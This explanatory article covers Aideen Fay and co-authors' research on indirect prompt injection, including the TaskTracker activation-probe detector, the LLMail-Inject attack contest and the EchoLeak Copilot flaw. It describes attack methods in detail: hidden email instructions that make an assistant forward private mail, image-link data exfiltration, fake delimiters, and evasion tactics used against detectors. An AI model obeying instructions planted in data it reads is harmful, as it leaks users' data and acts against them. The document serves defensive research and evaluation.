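# Aideen Fay's research on prompt-injection attacks and defenses for language models

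## Who is Aideen Fay, and what problem does the research address?

Aideen Fay is a security researcher at Microsoft who works on indirect prompt injection, an attack on software, such as Microsoft's Copilot, that is built around large language models (LLMs). The attacker places instructions in material that the model reads as data, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows them. With various co-authors, Fay has built a detector for these attacks, run a public contest to get past that detector and several other defenses, and studied how the attacks change the numbers a model computes internally.

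*Get my drift?* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2024) introduced TaskTracker, a detector that checks a model's internal state for signs that outside text has pulled the model away from the user's task. Fay and Sahar Abdelnabi, both at Microsoft at the time, are joint first authors and corresponding authors. The LLMail-Inject contest followed, running from December 2024 to February 2025. Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2025) lists Fay first among four core organizers, alongside Abdelnabi, Benjamin Pannell and Giovanni Cherubin, with eight more people from Microsoft, ETH Zurich and the Austrian institute ISTA. *The Shape of Adversarial Influence* (Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues, 2025) then used topology, the mathematics of shape, to compare a model's internal states with and without an attack. Fay shares equal credit for that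 paper with Inés García-Redondo and Qiquan Wang, and lists affiliations with the Microsoft Security Response Center, which investigates reports of vulnerabilities in the company's products, and the mathematics department of Imperial College London.

Fay's public research record consists of joint papers like these and Microsoft's pages about the contest. An outsider can't tell which idea came from whom, so the findings and opinions belong to the authors jointly.

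### Indirect prompt injection

Suppose an office worker asks an email assistant to summarize the morning's inbox. The application adds the text of the messages to the worker's request and passes everything to the model as one input. One message, from a stranger, contains a few lines about an invoice, followed by an instruction to find the most recent password-reset email and forward it to an outside address. If the model follows that instruction and the application lets it send mail, the password-reset email goes out, and the worker may see only the summary.

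In direct prompt injection, the user is the attacker, but in indirect prompt injection the user is the victim, as Microsoft explained in *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* (2025). The attacker only needs to get text in front of the model, whether through an email, a shared document or the output of a software tool. An attacker can hide the instructions from human readers by using white text on a white background, but the attack also works in a plain text file.

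The damage depends on what the application can do. Even an assistant that cannot send email can leak data. The injected text might get the model to include an image in its answer whose address points to the attacker's server and contains the user's data. When the user's browser tries to load the image, it sends the data to that server without anyone clicking. An assistant that can send messages could email phishing links to the user's colleagues, and the emails would pass the standard checks for forgery because they really did come from the user's account.

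### Why models confuse data with instructions

Developers train language models to follow instructions written in ordinary language and supplied at the moment of use. This makes the models useful, but it also makes them vulnerable to prompt injection, because the instructions arrive in the same stream of text as the material to work on. Abdelnabi and colleagues write that models cannot identify where an instruction came from and tend to carry out any sentence that looks like one, wherever it appears in the input. Applications do separate the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) from the user's request, but no standard mechanism guarantees that a block of data contains no instructions.

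Computer security has an older version of this problem. A computer's memory holds both programs and data, and attackers learned to disguise code as data and get the machine to run it. Some operating systems, including OpenBSD, responded by allowing a region of memory to be writable or executable, but never both. Abdelnabi and colleagues want the same boundary for language models, so that a model never executes anything that reached it as data.

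The analogy describes the goal but not how to reach it, because a processor can check the permissions on a region of memory before running what is there, and a language model has no comparable check. It processes the user's request and the stranger's email through the same calculations. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre makes this point in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*. In SQL injection, text typed into a web form runs as a database command, and programmers can largely prevent this by sending the command and the data to the database separately. For language models, the agency argues, detecting injections, training models to prioritize instructions and marking out the data are all attempts to impose a distinction on a technology that "inherently does not distinguish between the two". It would rather designers think of the model as a confusable deputy, meaning a program with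 legitimate powers that an attacker can trick into misusing them. The contest's organizers similarly call the failure an inherent limitation of LLMs in *LLMail-Inject* (2025), their paper on its results. If that is right, a detector can make successful attacks rarer but can't be the only protection for the user's files.

Indirect prompt injection differs from jailbreaking, in which someone coaxes a model into producing what its developer has forbidden, such as directions for making a weapon. A jailbreak matters because the request is harmful, but an injected instruction can be harmless and still be a problem because of where it came from. If an assistant obeys a line in an email asking it to write its summary in French, nobody is harmed, but someone other than the user has taken over part of its work. Abdelnabi and colleagues call any such departure from the user's task "task drift", and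 they count all of it as a vulnerability or a malfunction, even when the instruction is benign.

Microsoft uses a narrower definition, under which an injection is a vulnerability only when it has a security impact, such as leaked data or an action the user didn't intend. That seems sensible for a company sorting bug reports. The broader definition suits people building a detector, because they don't have to decide which instructions are malicious. Abdelnabi and colleagues thought that trying to define malicious instructions, or even instructions in general, would be too difficult and error-prone, so they looked at how the model reacts. The broad definition fits awkwardly with some ordinary requests. For example, a user who tells an assistant to "do what Maria asks in her last email" wants the model to take instructions from data.

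### EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot

The inbox example is close to a real case. In January 2025 researchers at Aim Security, a start-up, found that one email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word, Outlook and Teams, leak private data. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, reported the details in Fortune on June 11, the day Aim made them public. The attacker sends an innocent-looking email with hidden instructions for Copilot. Copilot scans the user's mail in the background, so it reads the email, follows the instructions and pulls sensitive material from internal files. It then hides where the instructions came from, so the user can't trace what happened. Security researchers call this a "zero-click" attack because the victim doesn't have to click on or open anything. Goldman describes it as the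 first known zero-click attack on an AI agent (a system that acts with some autonomy towards a goal).

Aim named the flaw EchoLeak. It is listed in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-32711, and Microsoft rated it critical, according to SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Microsoft told Goldman that it had fixed the flaw before any customer was affected. Consistent with that, the catalogue entry, GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), includes an assessment from three days after disclosure in which the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation, but judged that criminals could automate the attack. EchoLeak shows that indirect prompt injection worked against a widely used commercial product, though there is no sign that anyone used it to steal data.

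Adir Gruss, Aim's chief technology officer, told Goldman that Microsoft had tried to block this kind of attack on Copilot at several points along the chain. Aim's team needed about three months of reverse engineering to get through. Microsoft took about five months to fix the flaw, with a first fix in April and further problems turning up in May. Gruss traces the flaw to agents that handle "trusted and untrusted data in the same 'thought process'". Aim sells protection for AI agents and gains from alarm about them, but Abdelnabi and colleagues had published the same diagnosis the year before.

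### Kinds of defense

Microsoft separates deterministic defenses, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail, from probabilistic ones, which only make it less likely to succeed. An access rule that blocks the assistant from opening certain files is deterministic. The defenses that Fay and co-authors have built or tested are probabilistic, and they work in different ways.

A text classifier is a separate model that labels text as an injection or not based on its wording. Microsoft trained its classifier, Prompt Shields, on known injection techniques in several languages. When it flags text, the application has to block the text or respond in some other way.

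An LLM judge does the same job with a general-purpose language model. The developer prompts the model to decide whether a text contains an injection, without training it specially for the task.

Spotlighting changes the main model's input. The application marks the external data and uses the system prompt to tell the model not to follow instructions inside the marked text. The marking can be a pair of delimiters around the text, a special character between all the words, or an encoding such as base64, which turns the text into a string of letters and digits that the model can still decode.

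Other defenses change the model through training. To create an instruction hierarchy, developers train the model to prioritize some sources of instructions over others, such as a system prompt over a retrieved web page. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, one of the two models in the contest, had this training. Some researchers have fine-tuned models (trained them further on new examples) to obey only instructions between special markers. Others have used single-purpose models that never learned to follow instructions in general. Abdelnabi and colleagues note that these single-purpose models are of limited use to anyone who wants a general-purpose chatbot.

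TaskTracker detects prompt injections from the model's activations rather than from the wording of the text. It compares the activations before and after the model reads external data. This doesn't require retraining the model, but whoever runs the detector needs access to the model's internals, which developers who rent a model over the internet usually don't have.

### Activations, probes and the scoring of detectors

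A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for each token. In the models that Fay and colleagues studied, this list typically has 4,096 entries. Researchers have found that activations carry information about abstract things, including whether a statement is true, even though nobody assigns the entries a meaning in advance.

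A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read such information out. The kind that matters here is logistic regression. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and squeezes the sum into a score between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Here x is the list of activations, w the list of weights and b the constant. For TaskTracker's probe, x is the difference between two sets of activations, one from before the model reads the external data and one from after. Training finds values of w and b that push p towards 1 for known attacks and towards 0 for clean text. The method is appealing partly because it is so crude. If a weighted sum can tell attacks from clean text, even on kinds of text that were not in its training data, then the model's own processing has already largely separated the two.

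To turn a detector's scores into decisions, someone has to choose a threshold and flag every text that scores above it. Recall is the share of attacks that the detector flags at that threshold, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless texts.

Because attacks are rare, even a low false positive rate can produce far more false alarms than detections. If a mail service handles a million emails a day and 100 of them contain injections, a detector with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate will catch 95 of the attacks. It will also flag 9,999 harmless emails, or about 105 for every attack it catches.

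Researchers often use ROC AUC when they want a measure that doesn't depend on the choice of threshold. It is the area under the curve that plots recall against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. It equals the chance that the detector scores a random attack above a random clean example, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. ROC AUC can make a detector look better than it is. For example, a detector that scores 1% of harmless emails above every attack, and ranks everything else correctly, has a ROC AUC of 0.99. But at the same mail service, it would have to flag about 10,000 harmless emails before it caught a single attack.

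## How does TaskTracker find injected instructions, and how well did it do in its first tests?

Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues described TaskTracker in *Are you still on track!?*, which they posted on arXiv in June 2024. Abdelnabi and colleagues published a revised version, *Get my drift?*, in April 2025 at SaTML, the IEEE's conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. The results below come from the revised version, which tested six models instead of the original four.

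### From the user's request to the activation delta

Abdelnabi and colleagues assume the user's request is trustworthy and comes before the external data. They put no limits on what the request or the developer's system prompt can contain. They call the external data "clean" if it contains no injected task and "poisoned" if it does.

TaskTracker runs the model twice. On the first run, the model reads only the user's request, inside a template that asks it, before answering, to list the requests it has received. The template ends just before the list would begin, with the words "All requests that I am going to execute now are:". TaskTracker then records the last token's activations at each layer, without having the model write the list. Each token's activations can draw on all the text before it, so the last token's activations can serve as a summary of the whole input. The template is meant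 to make that summary mostly about tasks.

On the second run, the template holds the user's request and the external data together. The software records the last token's activations again and subtracts the first set from the second. At layer l, the activation delta is

d_l = h_l(T(u + e)) − h_l(T(u))

where u is the user's request, e is the external data, T is the template and h_l stands for the last token's activations at that layer. Clean data also changes the activations, since the model has read more text. The method depends on injected tasks changing them in a recognizably different way.

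Abdelnabi and colleagues also tried letting the model finish the sentence and reading its list of tasks. Models often gave vague answers, such as a promise to understand the context, or listed tasks that nobody had set. When the user asked how long humans had shaped the Amazon, one model's list included identifying key figures in the region's history. A model could also leave an injected task off the list and carry it out anyway.

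The template may not be necessary for the linear probe, which still reached a ROC AUC of 0.999 on Mistral 7B, the one model they tested without it. But their other detector, when trained on a block of late layers, scored 0.604 without the template and 0.994 with it. Later work on other probes gives some support for using a prompt of this kind. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) found that adding an instruction to classify the input improved detection of unfamiliar attacks by up to about four points of AUC (on a scale of 100).

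### Two ways to classify the change

The simpler detector is the logistic-regression probe, trained separately for each layer. Here is an invented example with two activations instead of thousands, weights of (2, −1) and a constant of −1:

| What the model has read | Activations | Delta | Weighted sum | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's request only | (0.2, 1.0) | | | |
| Request and clean data | (0.3, 1.1) | (0.1, 0.1) | −0.9 | 0.29 |
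| Request and poisoned data | (1.1, 0.4) | (0.9, −0.6) | 1.4 | 0.80 |

For the poisoned data, the weighted sum is 2 × 0.9 + 0.6 − 1 = 1.4, and the logistic function turns that into 0.80. With a threshold of 0.5, the probe would flag the poisoned data and pass the clean data.

The subtraction matters because users ask for different things. Suppose another user's request produces activations of (1.0, 0.3), and clean data moves them to (1.1, 0.4). The poisoned data produced the same final activations for the first user, so a probe given only those activations could not distinguish the two cases. But the second user's delta is (0.1, 0.1), which gives a score of 0.29. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, note that TaskTracker's comparison holds the conversation fixed, whereas ordinary injection probes can learn to rely on where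 an attack appears in the conversation.

The other detector uses a small neural network that reads several layers at once and converts their activations into an embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers. Training teaches the network to place an input with clean data close to the user's request alone, and an input with poisoned data far from it. Each training step uses triplets of activations: a_u from the request alone, a_c from the request with clean data and a_p from a request with poisoned data. The network E tries to minimize the triplet loss,

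L = max(0, ‖E(a_u) − E(a_c)‖² − ‖E(a_u) − E(a_p)‖² + 0.3)

which reaches zero once the poisoned input is farther away than the clean one by at least 0.3 in squared distance. If the squared distances are 0.2 and 0.4, for example, the loss is 0.1 and the network still has something to learn.

When Abdelnabi and colleagues fixed the triplets in advance, the training loss soon fell almost to zero, but the network did badly on new data, presumably because most of the triplets were too easy. The researchers got better results by searching each batch of 2,500 for poisoned examples that the network still placed too close to the user's request. Once trained, TaskTracker measures the distance between the embeddings of the request with and without the external data, and flags the data if that distance exceeds a threshold.

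### Training on harmless instructions

The training data consists of pairs that differ only in the injected task. For the external data, Abdelnabi and colleagues used paragraphs from SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages. The user's request was either one of those questions or a general job such as summarizing or translating. They poisoned a paragraph by inserting an instruction at the beginning, in the middle or at the end. GPT-4 wrote a sentence to go before the instruction, urging the model to follow it. The instructions were mostly everyday requests from Alpaca, a public dataset, along with trivia questions and simple language tasks.

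This procedure produced 418,110 clean examples and as many poisoned ones. The team deliberately left out jailbreaks and malicious instructions. Under their broad definition of task drift, a harmless request, such as one for a poem, is as useful for training as a malicious one.

The test set had 62,268 examples. Half were poisoned with kinds of injection that weren't in the training data, including programming tasks, harmful questions and jailbreaks. The sentences introducing the injections resembled known attacks, such as telling the model to ignore previous prompts.

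Inserting an instruction makes a paragraph longer, so a detector could have learned to flag long texts. To guard against this, the team took the clean test examples from HotPotQA, another collection of questions, whose entries usually run to several paragraphs. A detector that relied on length would have flagged many of them. But most of the poisoned test examples were SQuAD paragraphs, so the clean and poisoned examples differed in their source as well as in the injections. The detectors had not trained on HotPotQA and couldn't have learned that it was always clean, but some accidental difference between the collections might still have raised or lowered the scores.

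### Near-perfect scores on 2024 models

Abdelnabi and colleagues tested six open models of the 2024 generation, with between 3.8 billion and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). These are the linear probe's ROC AUC scores:

| Model | First layer | Best layer tested | Last layer tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 3.8B | 0.724 | 0.998 | 0.996 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.701 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
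| Llama-3 8B | 0.738 | 0.994 | 0.972 |
| Phi-3 14B | 0.616 | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.829 | 0.999 | 0.995 |
| Llama-3 70B | 0.668 | 0.994 | 0.933 |

The best layer scored above 0.99 for every model. Choosing it by its test score slightly overstates the detector's performance, but for the five smaller models every layer tested after the first scored at least 0.955. The choice of layer mattered more on Llama-3 70B, because the signal weakened in the later layers. The embedding detector reached at least 0.98 at its best, so its added complexity didn't improve on a weighted sum. It was also more sensitive to the choice of layers, scoring 0.833 on one block of Llama-3 70B's layers.

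The probe scored 0.9986 when trained on 5% of the data, about 40,000 examples. A company adapting the detector to its own application might therefore need only a fairly small dataset.

The team also compared the probe on Phi-3 14B with two text classifiers, Microsoft's Prompt Shields and Meta's publicly downloadable Prompt Guard. TaskTracker scored 0.996, which means it ranks a clean example above an attack in about 1 of 250 random pairs. Prompt Shields scored 0.988 (about 1 in 83) and Prompt Guard 0.974 (about 1 in 38).

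It's impressive that a probe trained only on harmless instructions beat classifiers trained to recognize attacks. But the test used TaskTracker's own definition of an injection, which counts a harmless programming request inside a paragraph as an attack. A classifier built to find malicious text might reasonably give some such requests a low score. The comparison also doesn't show how many attacks each detector would catch at a false positive rate that a mail service could tolerate.

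A harder test used about 13,000 examples from a private Microsoft dataset, including documents of more than 10,000 tokens, several languages, encoded text, computer code, synthetic emails and very subtle injections. The probe's score fell to 0.934, above Prompt Guard's 0.728 but below the 0.959 of Microsoft's proprietary classifier, which had been trained on similar data. After Abdelnabi and colleagues retrained the probe on the classifier's training data, it scored 0.989. The 0.934 is probably the better guide to how the detector would perform in an unfamiliar application, while the improvement after retraining shows how much suitable training data helps. Outsiders can't repeat this test because Microsoft can't release the dataset.

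Researchers can test the detector because Microsoft's *TaskTracker* page provides the code and the trained probes. Wen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Defending against Indirect Prompt Injection by Instruction Detection*, ran the released detector on Wikipedia and news articles with injected instructions. It classified 89% to 96% of them correctly. Its accuracy fell to about 71% when the injection closely resembled the user's request, such as when the user wanted a translation into Chinese and the injected instruction was to translate into Japanese.

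Abdelnabi and colleagues had tried almost the same thing, with pairs of translation requests in 25 languages, and reported ROC AUC scores of 0.999 at most layers. The results may differ because accuracy depends on the detector's threshold and ROC AUC doesn't. A detector can rank attacks above clean text and still misclassify many of them if its threshold doesn't suit the new data. The original figures are also in some doubt, because the paper gives the same ones, layer by layer, for a different experiment. Wen and colleagues were promoting a rival detector, but their result is a good reason not to rely on TaskTracker when the attacker can guess what the user will ask.

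### What the detector responds to

A detector with these scores might only be detecting questions or sudden changes of subject. To check, Abdelnabi and colleagues put the same questions into both the clean and the poisoned text. The poisoned text included an instruction to answer a question about the paragraph. In the clean text, GPT-4 worked the question into the prose, in the style of "you may be wondering: what's the capital of France? The answer is Paris".

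Probes on the early layers of Phi-3 3.8B could barely tell the two apart, scoring 0.618 at the first layer and 0.577 at layer 7. Layer 7 had scored 0.997 on the main test, so a high score on that test can come from cues that have little to do with whether the text gives the model an order. At layers 15, 23 and 31, the scores were 0.989, 0.997 and 0.994. These later-layer results are the strongest evidence in the paper that the detector responds to instructions and not just to questions, but they aren't conclusive. Every injection in this experiment began with the same phrase, "Now also please answer the following", and the probe may have responded to wording like that.

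To test whether the detector responds to successful attacks or merely to attempts, the team had the models answer the poisoned examples without the template. GPT-4 sorted the answers by whether the model had carried out the injected task, refused it or left it out. The average embedding distances were similar in all three groups.

TaskTracker can catch an attack without predicting whether the model will follow the injected instructions, which is mostly good for a security tool. But it also flags attacks that would have failed. "Task drift" is a slightly misleading name for what it detects, since the model may have stuck to the user's task throughout.

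Another experiment seems to suggest the opposite. The user asks for a summary of a conversation between a person and ChatGPT, which is full of instructions that the model should ignore. For Mixtral 8x7B, the average distance was 1.15 when the user's request only described the text as a conversation. It fell to 1.03 when the request added markers and told the model not to follow anything inside them, and to 0.54 when the warning was much more forceful. Ordinary clean examples averaged 0.55 and poisoned ones 1.57. Abdelnabi and colleagues conclude that the detector picks out instructions the model is likely to act on.

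That is hard to reconcile with the finding that distances were about the same whether or not the model obeyed. Perhaps a forceful warning changes how the model processes the whole conversation, while an ordinary injection has a detectable effect even when the model ignores it. The team also generated only one answer per example, so some injections that seemed to fail might have succeeded on another try. The clearer lesson for developers is that without a strong warning in the prompt, a harmless conversation can look more like an attack than like clean text.

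Abdelnabi and colleagues say they don't know what the activations capture. The deltas might reflect the meaning of the tasks or the structure of the text, such as an instruction in an unusual place. The researchers lean towards structure as the explanation for the good scores in early layers. The experiment with naturally worded questions suggests that later layers capture something beyond structure, but it doesn't show what.

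### First attempts to evade it

The team wrote two attacks aimed at TaskTracker. In one, they told the model to carry out the injected task without mentioning it. In the other, they claimed that the injected task was a step towards the user's original goal. Neither worked. On Mixtral 8x7B, the average distances were 1.65 and 1.57, at least as high as for ordinary injections. The detector also worked against an attack on spotlighting, in which the injected text included a fake end marker and an announcement of new instructions. The average distance there was 1.46, far above that for clean examples.

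Long injections looked more promising for an attacker because jailbreaks, which were much longer than the other injections, produced smaller distances on some models. Abdelnabi and colleagues suspect that a short command stands out more from ordinary text than a long one does. They argue that attackers can't always use long injections, because a search tool may not retrieve a document that is mostly instructions. But an attacker who emails the victim directly may not have to worry about search rankings.

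Testing TaskTracker on two attacks that its designers wrote by hand gives only weak evidence of security, and the team said future attacks might get through. In the contest that followed, the Phi-3 14B version of TaskTracker caught 76% of the first-phase attacks that triggered the assistant's email tool, according to *LLMail-Inject*, and versions on newer models caught more.

### Cost and access

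Preparing TaskTracker for a model took 36 to 96 hours to collect the activations for the whole dataset, and another 12 hours on one high-end graphics processor to train the embedding network.

Running it takes much less computation. The model reads the user's request once on its own and once with the external data, without generating any text, and the probe itself adds very little. An application needs to run the check only when new external data arrives. Without the template, the detector could reuse activations that the model computes anyway while preparing its answer, so it would add almost no computation.

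Access to activations is a bigger obstacle for companies that rent their models. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest using a second model, possibly a smaller one, only for detection. The contest's organizers did this, using activations from Phi models to protect an assistant that ran on GPT-4o-mini. But the detector then measures how the second model reacts to the text, so it may miss an attack if that model fails to recognize an instruction that the assistant would follow, for example because it handles fewer languages.

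## What happened when 839 people attacked the defenses in LLMail-Inject?

TaskTracker's designers had tried two ways of evading it, and a determined attacker may think of many more. In December 2024, Fay, Abdelnabi and the other organizers opened LLMail-Inject, a public contest to break TaskTracker and several other defenses. Over two phases, 839 people made 461,640 submissions containing 208,095 different prompts, according to *LLMail-Inject*. The organizers released the submissions and the contest's code.

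The contestants were adaptive attackers, meaning they knew which defense they faced and could revise an attack after each failure. This is a harder test than a fixed set of attacks. A detector that blocks 99% of a fixed set can still fail when an attacker keeps revising until something gets through.

### The email assistant and the rules

The contest simulated an email service called LLMail, with an assistant that could answer questions about a user's messages and send mail on the user's behalf. A contestant wrote the subject and body of one email to the user, trying to make the assistant send an email that the user hadn't asked for.

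LLMail-Inject had four scenarios. In the first, the user asked for a summary of the two most recent emails, and in the second, of the ten most recent. The attacker's email was always included in both. In the third, the user asked about a particular topic and a search component picked ten emails from the mailbox, so the attacker's email had to look relevant enough to be picked. The fourth was similar, but the attacker also had to get sensitive data out of the user's mail.

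The organizers ran each scenario on two models, Microsoft's Phi-3-medium (the 14-billion-parameter model from the earlier tests) and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. They paired each model with five defense settings: spotlighting, the text classifier Prompt Shields, an LLM judge, TaskTracker, and all four together. That made 40 levels, which teams could attempt in any order.

To solve a level, a team's email had to reach the model, escape detection and trigger the correct tool call, the command that makes the software send the email the attacker wanted. After each attempt, the contest website showed the team which of these conditions its email had met, even if a detector had caught it. A team could therefore first find text that triggered the tool call, then work on disguising that text.

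The scenario descriptions also told contestants what the user would ask for, which removed one of TaskTracker's possible advantages. Abdelnabi and colleagues had argued that it is harder to fool a defense that makes comparisons with the user's request if the attacker doesn't know the request, because the same attack has to work for any request.

In other ways the contestants knew less than a real attacker might. They never saw the assistant's answers, and the organizers withheld the name of the email-sending tool and filtered it out of incoming messages. The winner of the first phase told Microsoft that a real attacker "would test on their own accounts first" and read the replies. But the organizers also fixed the models' random seed, so contestants got more consistent feedback than a commercial product would give.

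Teams had one to five members and could submit once a minute. Microsoft barred its own employees and the staff and students of ETH Zurich and ISTA. The scoring rewarded speed and difficulty. A team earned 34,000 points for a level if it was the first and only team to solve it, but the first team kept only about 7,900 if ten teams solved the level. Strong teams therefore had a reason to spend their time on the best-defended levels, which matters when comparing how often teams beat each defense.

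### Two phases, with stronger defenses in the second

The first phase began on December 9, 2024. Microsoft's *Announcing the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* offered $10,000 in prizes, with $4,000 for the top team, and set a closing date of January 20. The rules allowed an extension if at least a tenth of the levels had each been solved by fewer than four teams, and the contest continued into February. By the end, Microsoft counted 621 participants in 224 teams and 370,724 submissions. The top two teams each solved 36 of the 40 levels, and the next two each solved 35.

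The winners got past the defenses with varied and mostly not very technical methods. The top scorer built up short prompts step by step instead of starting with long, complicated ones. A team from the security company Trend Micro adapted its attacks to differences between the two models. Another prizewinner imitated the markers that separate speakers in a model's input, and tried other languages and random changes to the text. The second-prize winner, Tran Huu Bach, treated the contest as a puzzle and thought it suitable for beginners.

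The second phase opened on March 13, 2025, and ran into April, with a separate prize pool of $6,000. It reused two of the scenarios, and the organizers strengthened nearly everything else:

- They added a blocklist to stop attacks that had succeeded in the first phase, including paraphrases of them.
- They cleaned up incoming text before the model read it.
- They rewrote the LLM judge's prompt, installed the latest version of Prompt Shields and moved TaskTracker to newer models.
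- They changed the system prompt and the user's request to discourage the assistant from following instructions in emails.

Contestants made another 90,916 submissions. The organizers made all these changes at once, so the results can't show how much any one of them helped. A fall in successful attacks could come from a better detector, the blocklist, or a user who now phrased requests more carefully than most people do.

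### Attacks that worked were easier to detect

About 3,000 of the roughly 371,000 submissions in the first phase (0.8%) met every condition. Some failed because the search component never retrieved them, some because a detector flagged them, and many because the assistant didn't follow their instructions.

In *LLMail-Inject*, emails that evaded the detectors were less likely to trigger the email tool. The assistant called the tool in about 4% of undetected cases, compared with about 19% of detected ones.

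This suggests that attackers faced a trade-off. A blunt, insistent instruction is more likely to make the model comply, but it is also easier to detect. Softening the wording or burying the instruction in ordinary prose may get it past the detector, but the assistant may then fail to act on it. Abdelnabi and colleagues had predicted this for TaskTracker, reasoning that instructions subtle enough to evade it might also fail to affect the model.

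The percentages don't prove that disguising a given attack weakens it, because the two groups contain different emails from different teams and levels. The levels with only spotlighting had no detector, so the contest recorded every email there as undetected. Many undetected emails may also have been early, clumsy attempts that would never have worked. Still, one would expect a gap that large if attackers lost some control over the assistant by evading a detector.

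The trade-off is useful to someone defending a mailbox, but it isn't sufficient. An attacker who can send more emails for free doesn't need a high success rate. The 0.8% figure is per attempt, and most teams made many attempts.

### How often teams beat each defense

A team success rate allows for this persistence, since it gives the share of teams attempting a level that eventually solved it. These are the rates for the fourth scenario, in which attackers had to extract data, with GPT-4o-mini as the assistant:

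| Defense | Team success rate |
|---|---|
| Text classifier (Prompt Shields) | 0.600 |
| Spotlighting | 0.529 |
| TaskTracker | 0.440 |
| LLM judge | 0.318 |
| All together | 0.166 |

TaskTracker did better than the text classifier, as it had in the tests on fixed data, but worse than the LLM judge. The average number of attempts a team needed for its first success follows the same order, at 89 against the classifier, 159 against TaskTracker and 506 against the judge. At one submission a minute, that is about 1.5, 2.7 and 8.5 hours. These averages leave out the teams that gave up, so they understate the work for a typical team.

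Combining the defenses helped. Nearly 17% of the teams that tried the combined level found a single email that got past every defense. If the chances of beating each defense were independent, multiplying the four separate success rates would give only about 4%. A likely reason for the gap is that skill carries over, so a team able to beat the judge had a better than average chance against the rest. The scoring system may also have drawn stronger teams to the combined level.

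Teams chose which levels to attempt, so differences between closely ranked defenses should be treated with some caution. TaskTracker's designers were also among the organizers who set up the contest and configured its defenses, which is a conflict of interest. But their detector didn't come first, and the defense that teams beat most often was also Microsoft's. Other researchers can check much of the analysis using the released code and data, but they can't fully repeat the comparison because Microsoft hasn't released the Prompt Shields model and has upgraded it since the first phase.

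### A near-perfect detector that missed a quarter of the attacks

The organizers also replayed contest attacks through the detectors, which let them compare versions of TaskTracker on the same emails. TaskTracker's recall ranged from 76% to 95% on first-phase attacks and from 90% to 99.8% on second-phase attacks, depending on which model's activations it read.

The 76% recall is for the version that reads Phi-3 14B, the model on which Abdelnabi and colleagues had reported a ROC AUC of 0.996. Both figures can be right because recall depends on the threshold and ROC AUC doesn't. In the replay, the organizers set a strict threshold of 0.99, so the probe flagged only emails with very high scores.

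Suppose a detector scores 76% of attacks above every harmless text. It scores the other 24% above all harmless texts except the top 1%. The ROC AUC is then

0.76 × 1 + 0.24 × 0.99 = 0.998

which looks close to perfect. But if the operator sets the threshold just high enough to avoid flagging any harmless text, the detector catches only 76% of the attacks. The rest are in the right order relative to nearly everything, and they still get through.

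The attacks were different too. Nobody had revised the attacks used to measure the 0.996 ROC AUC after seeing TaskTracker catch them, whereas contestants were looking for ones the probe would miss. Without a ROC AUC for the contest emails, it's impossible to tell how much of the lost recall came from the strict threshold and how much from the new attacks.

The higher recall of the other versions isn't clear evidence that they are more secure, because first-phase contestants had adapted their attacks to the deployed detector, not to versions that use newer models. The second phase is more informative, since TaskTracker had moved to newer models and contestants could adapt to the change. But they also had to get past the blocklist and the other new defenses, which may have pushed them towards texts that happened to be easy for TaskTracker to detect.

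Many of the replayed attacks came from levels with other defenses, where contestants had no reason to worry about activations. Recall on this mixture may therefore be higher than it would be on attacks written to defeat TaskTracker alone. The team success rate of 44% is a better guide to how TaskTracker performs when people target it.

### False alarms on ordinary email

The organizers measured false alarms by running the defenses on 1,000 emails from Enron, an American energy company whose staff emails became public after it collapsed. Two versions of TaskTracker flagged 4.0% and 5.7% of the emails, and all the defenses together flagged 10%.

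For someone who gets 100 emails a day, TaskTracker would flag about four to six harmless ones, and the full set of defenses would flag about ten. If the assistant ignores flagged emails, its morning summary will leave out about a tenth of the mail when all the defenses are on, and the user may not know what is missing. At a service that handles a million emails a day, TaskTracker alone would raise 40,000 to 57,000 false alarms.

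Combining the defenses cut the teams' success rate to about half of what it was against the judge alone, but each added detector brings its own false alarms. Developers could reduce the harm from these by asking the user to approve any outgoing email after a flag instead of hiding the flagged message, though people who see such requests ten times a day may soon approve them without reading them.

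The false positive rates can't be paired with the recall figures from the replay, because the organizers used the contest's own thresholds for the Enron emails and the 0.99 threshold for the replayed attacks. For example, TaskTracker's 95% recall and 4% false positive rate may come from different thresholds. The Enron emails are also more than twenty years old and include few of the automated notices and marketing messages that fill a modern inbox, many of which contain instructions for the reader.

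The contest's dataset can't fill this gap because it contains only attacks. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026), which uses the dataset to test a different kind of detector, created harmless emails by having a language model rewrite each of 272 attack emails without the injection. The rest of the message stays the same, so a detector can't succeed just by recognizing the subject matter. But an attack email with the injection removed still differs from a normal email, so false alarm rates on these rewrites may not carry over to normal emails.

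### Old attacks on newer models

The two models in the contest date from 2024. In the revised version of *LLMail-Inject*, the organizers replayed contest attacks on several other models, some released after the paper's first version in June 2025. The attacks succeeded 58% of the time on GPT-4o, 47% on GPT-5 mini and about 22% on GPT-5. On Meta SecAlign, which Meta trained to resist prompt injection, they succeeded 32% of the time.

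GPT-5's lower rate is encouraging, particularly because a model built for this purpose did worse. But contestants wrote these emails for Phi-3-medium and GPT-4o-mini, and nobody revised them for the new targets. More than a fifth still worked on GPT-5, and an attacker who could practice on it would probably do better.

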